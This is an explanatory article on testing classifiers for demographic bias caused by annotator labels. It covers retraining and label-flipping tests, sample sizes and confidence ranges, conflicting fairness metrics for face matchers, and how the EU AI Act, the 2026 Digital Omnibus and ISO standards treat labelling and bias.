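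The limit applies to each group's error rate because the gap between groups can close even when a model gets worse for everyone. If false positives and false negatives cause different harms, each needs its own limit.

This definition describes a training process, since the labels behind a finished model can't change. Outsiders who can only submit inputs to a product, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, can measure error rates only for a model trained on the labels the company used.

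### Four tests

A developer with access to the training data can run these tests in order:

1. Retrain the model on labels from a different pool of annotators.
2. Flip known shares of one group's labels and retrain again.
3. Score all the models on independently labelled data.
4. Report the result for each subgroup with its uncertainty.

In the retraining test, a new pool of annotators labels the same examples, and a second model is trained on their labels with everything else unchanged. The two pools should differ in whatever might affect their labels. For tweets, one pool could be people who use a dialect and the other people who don't. If both pools misread the dialect in the same way, the two models will match and the test won't reveal the bias.

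Each pool needs several training runs, because a model's error rate also varies by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 percentage points, five runs per pool give a margin of error of about 2.9 points on the difference between the pools, and ten runs give about 1.9.

The flipping test can follow the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, but their flip rates of 20%, 80% and 100% are too far apart to find the rate at which a system first exceeds its limit. In the chest X-rays, the gap in true positive rate between men and women rose from 9 points at a 20% flip rate to 40 at 80%. A developer could raise the rate in steps of 5 points to the top of the stated range, then repeat the test with flips in the other direction and with flips concentrated on one kind of case.

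The added flips come on top of any bias already in the labels. If annotators have flipped a share ν₀ of a group's positives and the developer flips a share f of those that remain, the total is

1 − (1 − ν₀)(1 − f).

With 20% already flipped, adding 22% brings the total to about 37.6%, just past the tipping point in the example. The test therefore measures how much more bias the system can take, but not how much it has already absorbed.

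The test labels have to come from a record, a measurement, or people who did not label the training data, and those people should label without seeing the model's answers. Errors in the test labels also limit how low an error rate a developer can confirm. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 2% errors, so the test can't confirm that a model meets a 1% limit.

Certification does not always involve independent labels. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment of a facial emotion classifier, based on a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The classifier's accuracy was 69.78% on female faces and 66.22% on male faces, a gap of 3.56 points. The training and test images came from the same dataset. If its annotators judged men's and women's expressions differently, as Chen and Joo found in other datasets, the test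 labels would be biased too, and the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Auditors also have to sort the test cases into groups, and they often use software to do this. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that more reliable group labels make estimates of fairness less biased and less variable. Lafargue and colleagues' statistical test for whether a face dataset represents groups equally allows for mistakes in the predicted group labels, whereas ordinary tests assume the labels are correct.

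### Sample sizes and the result that fails a system

An error rate measured on a sample is an estimate. For a measured rate p among n people, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

IBM's error rate of 34.7% among about 271 darker-skinned women has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, which puts the true rate for similar portraits between roughly 29% and 40%. Halving that margin would require four times as many women, and reducing it to 2 points would require about 2,200.

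The formula breaks down when a system makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The useful question in that case is how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no errors. The answer is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n. Microsoft's service made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men in 2017, so its true rate could still have been almost 0.8%. To show that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 people if the system makes no errors, 473 if it makes one and 628 if it makes two. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 people and no errors.

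A decision rule can use these ranges directly. The system passes if the top of the range is below the limit for every group in every scenario. It fails if the whole range is above the limit for any group in any scenario. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the developer needs more data and should not count it as a pass.

The table applies this rule to the error rates on darker-skinned women in the August 2018 retest, with an illustrative limit of 5%. The ranges leave a 5% chance of error at each end.

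| Service | Errors among 271 | Measured rate | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 3.3% | Pass |
| Face++ | 11 | 4.1% | 2.3% to 6.6% | Undecided |
| IBM | 46 | 17.0% | 13% to 21% | Fail |

Face++ scored below the limit, but a sample of 271 people is too small to show that its true rate is also below the limit. Microsoft passed, but that result applies only to the labels used to train the version on sale that month. It doesn't show whether Microsoft would have passed with labels from other annotators.

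Comparing error rates between two groups takes more people than checking one group's rate against a limit. Suppose a system errs on 5% of group A and 10% of group B. A tester needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate in B is 7%, the tester needs about 2,200 per group, and if it is 6%, about 8,200. A small audit that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a real one.

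Extra photographs of the same people help less than photographs of new people, because a system that misclassifies someone once will probably do so again. If the correlation between errors on the same person is 0.5, ten photographs of each of 271 people are about as informative as one photograph of each of 490 people.

Requiring a system to pass in every group keeps a bad system's chance of passing at 5% or less, since any group over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. But it also makes a good system more likely to fail. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing in each of eight groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 43% chance of passing in all of them. Using larger samples is a better way to reduce this problem than loosening the limit.

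### Tasks without a reference

For questions such as whether a post is offensive, there may be no reference labels to score against. A developer can still score the same system against several defensible sets of labels and check whether the verdict changes. A set of labels is defensible if someone can justify it by the system's purpose. For example, labels from the people a post targets would qualify, as would labels from trained moderators who apply the platform's written rule. Labels from people who can't follow the post's dialect would be hard to defend.

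Suppose a filter removes 50 of 200 posts written in a dialect. Three groups of people label all 200.

| Whose labels | Posts labelled offensive | Harmless posts removed | Offensive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General crowdworkers | 60 | 5 of 140 (4%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Speakers of the dialect | 20 | 32 of 180 (18%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Moderators applying the rule | 30 | 24 of 170 (14%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

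The filter's decisions are the same in every row. If the platform lets the filter remove at most 10% of harmless posts, the filter passes by the crowdworkers' labels and fails by the other two. Which row is right cannot be settled with more statistics, so the platform has to say whose judgement its filter follows. If it has told users that moderators enforce a written rule, the filter fails.

The platform should make that choice before it sees the results, since otherwise it could pick the row with the best number. Publishing all three rows lets readers who disagree with the choice see the result under the one they prefer. If a system passes under every labelling, the disagreement between annotators doesn't affect the decision.

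A robustness test can vary the wording and layout of the task as well as the annotators. The twelve versions of one labelling task in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* are a useful model, because if a system passes with only one of several reasonable layouts, its result depends partly on the layout.

### When fairness metrics disagree

Even with perfect labels, two fairness metrics can give opposite verdicts on the same system. In October 2026, Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* presented research on this problem by the testing company Fime and academic partners. The researchers concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. According to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, they compared 19 metrics under varied conditions, and the right metric depends on the type of bias.

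Fime sells testing services, so it benefits if customers think fairness is complicated to measure. But a small example can show the conflict. Two hypothetical face matching systems each use one threshold for everybody.

| | Matcher 1 | Matcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons, groups A and B | 1 and 10 | 20 and 40 |
| Missed matches, groups A and B | 3% and 3% | 1% and 5% |
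| Ratio of false match rates | 10 | 2 |
| Difference in false matches per 100,000 | 9 | 20 |

Matcher 2 looks fairer by the ratio and Matcher 1 by the difference. Someone in group B worried about false matches would prefer Matcher 1, because its rate for B is lower than Matcher 2's rate for either group.

Combining the numbers into one score moves the disagreement into the formula. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, applied two earlier measures to 126 algorithms, found the results hard to interpret, and proposed a new one called GARBE. It uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

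GARBE = α × G(false match rates) + (1 − α) × G(false non-match rates).

For two groups with rates x₁ and x₂, G is |x₁ − x₂| / (x₁ + x₂), so 0 means equal rates. The weight α sets how much false matches matter compared with missed matches. With α at 0.5, Matcher 1 scores 0.41 and Matcher 2 scores 0.50, so Matcher 1 is fairer. With α at 0.75, the scores are 0.61 and 0.42, so Matcher 2 is fairer. A border agency worried about travellers stuck at a gate could justify a lower α than a police force worried about false leads.

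The threshold also affects the result. Some studies give each group its own threshold, chosen to maximise accuracy for that group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such results for comparison with older work but strongly discourages the practice, because it makes a system look fairer than it would be with a single threshold. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends one threshold for all groups. *A Study of Bias Estimation in Biometric Systems* varies this shared threshold to measure how each metric changes, using a method meant for certifiers who have only partial knowledge of how a system works.

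The choice of metric can change which of two systems ranks as more accurate overall. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compared two face matchers, ArcFace and FaceNet, on many resamples of the test data. FaceNet was better in practically every resample when the metric averaged over all possible thresholds, but ArcFace was better in practically every resample when the threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people. A buyer could therefore see a narrow uncertainty range and still choose the wrong system if the metric doesn't fit the intended use.

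One other study of the problem, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), is much weaker evidence. It grouped people by the first letter of their names and calculated an index of disagreement between accuracy, false positives and false negatives. All three measures rank the groups in the same order from best to worst, but the published formula counts this as strong disagreement, because high accuracy is good, high error rates are bad, and the formula reverses neither. The table of results also pairs 90% accuracy with error rates of 5% and 3%, which is arithmetically impossible.

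Biased test labels alone can make metrics conflict, as in the flip model. A certifier should therefore check whether annotators labeled the groups by the same standard before deciding which metric to rely on.

No summary score is needed if each group has a separate limit for each kind of error. With limits of 15 false matches per 100,000 and 4% missed matches, Matcher 1 passes and Matcher 2 fails on both. This approach is compatible with ISO/IEC 19795-10. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that the 2024 standard calls for reporting differences and ratios between groups for both error rates, but prescribes no single fairness metric. Anyone with the underlying rates can calculate whichever metric they prefer.

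### The EU AI Act and international standards

The main data requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition and software that categorises people by sensitive or protected characteristics inferred from their biometric data, which probably covers gender classification. General content moderation is not on the list, so the requirements don't apply to most hate speech classifiers.

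Article 10 covers the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system. Its provider, usually the developer, must follow suitable practices for preparing the data, and the article names annotation and labelling among them. The provider must also:

- state its assumptions about what the data measure, a step that might have exposed the use of medical spending as a stand-in for illness;
- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination;
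- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

An annex to the Act adds that the technical documentation must describe labelling procedures.

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions in Article 10(5). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, adds Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A company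 with a hate speech classifier could therefore use data on authors' ethnicity to check for bias, even though the duties in Article 10 don't apply to it.

The permission remains an exception for cases of strict necessity, and the same safeguards apply as before. The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It may not pass the data to other parties, which could make it difficult to bring in an outside auditor.

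The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Article 4a already applies so that companies can start checking for bias early, but Article 10's duties do not yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the listed high-risk uses, including biometric ones. For AI built into regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

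The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

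Two international standards are relevant. ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives guidance on organising the labelling of training data for supervised learning. ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* announced its approval. Its error rates concern matching people's identities, which can be checked against records. A company's system could do well on these measures while another of its products reproduced its annotators' ideas of what an angry face looks like.

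None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for a group or specifies the range of annotator error that a system must withstand. They also don't require a second pool of annotators, a flipping test or independently labelled test data. A provider could document its guidelines, its annotators' training and a high rate of agreement, and still have wrong labels because the annotators shared the same misreading.

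Ceccon and colleagues criticise the Act for not specifying how providers should look for bias, and propose a "Data Bias Profile" with a separate measure for each of three problems: underrepresentation, label bias, and features that reveal a person's group. To measure label bias, a developer trains a classifier on the dataset's own labels and compares how well it ranks positives above negatives within each group and across the groups. A value of 0 means no difference. In the flip model's example, the measure is 0 with correct labels and about 0.19 when annotators flip 40% of group B's positives. But a real difference between the groups can produce the same value, so a provider that finds a high value still needs reference labels.
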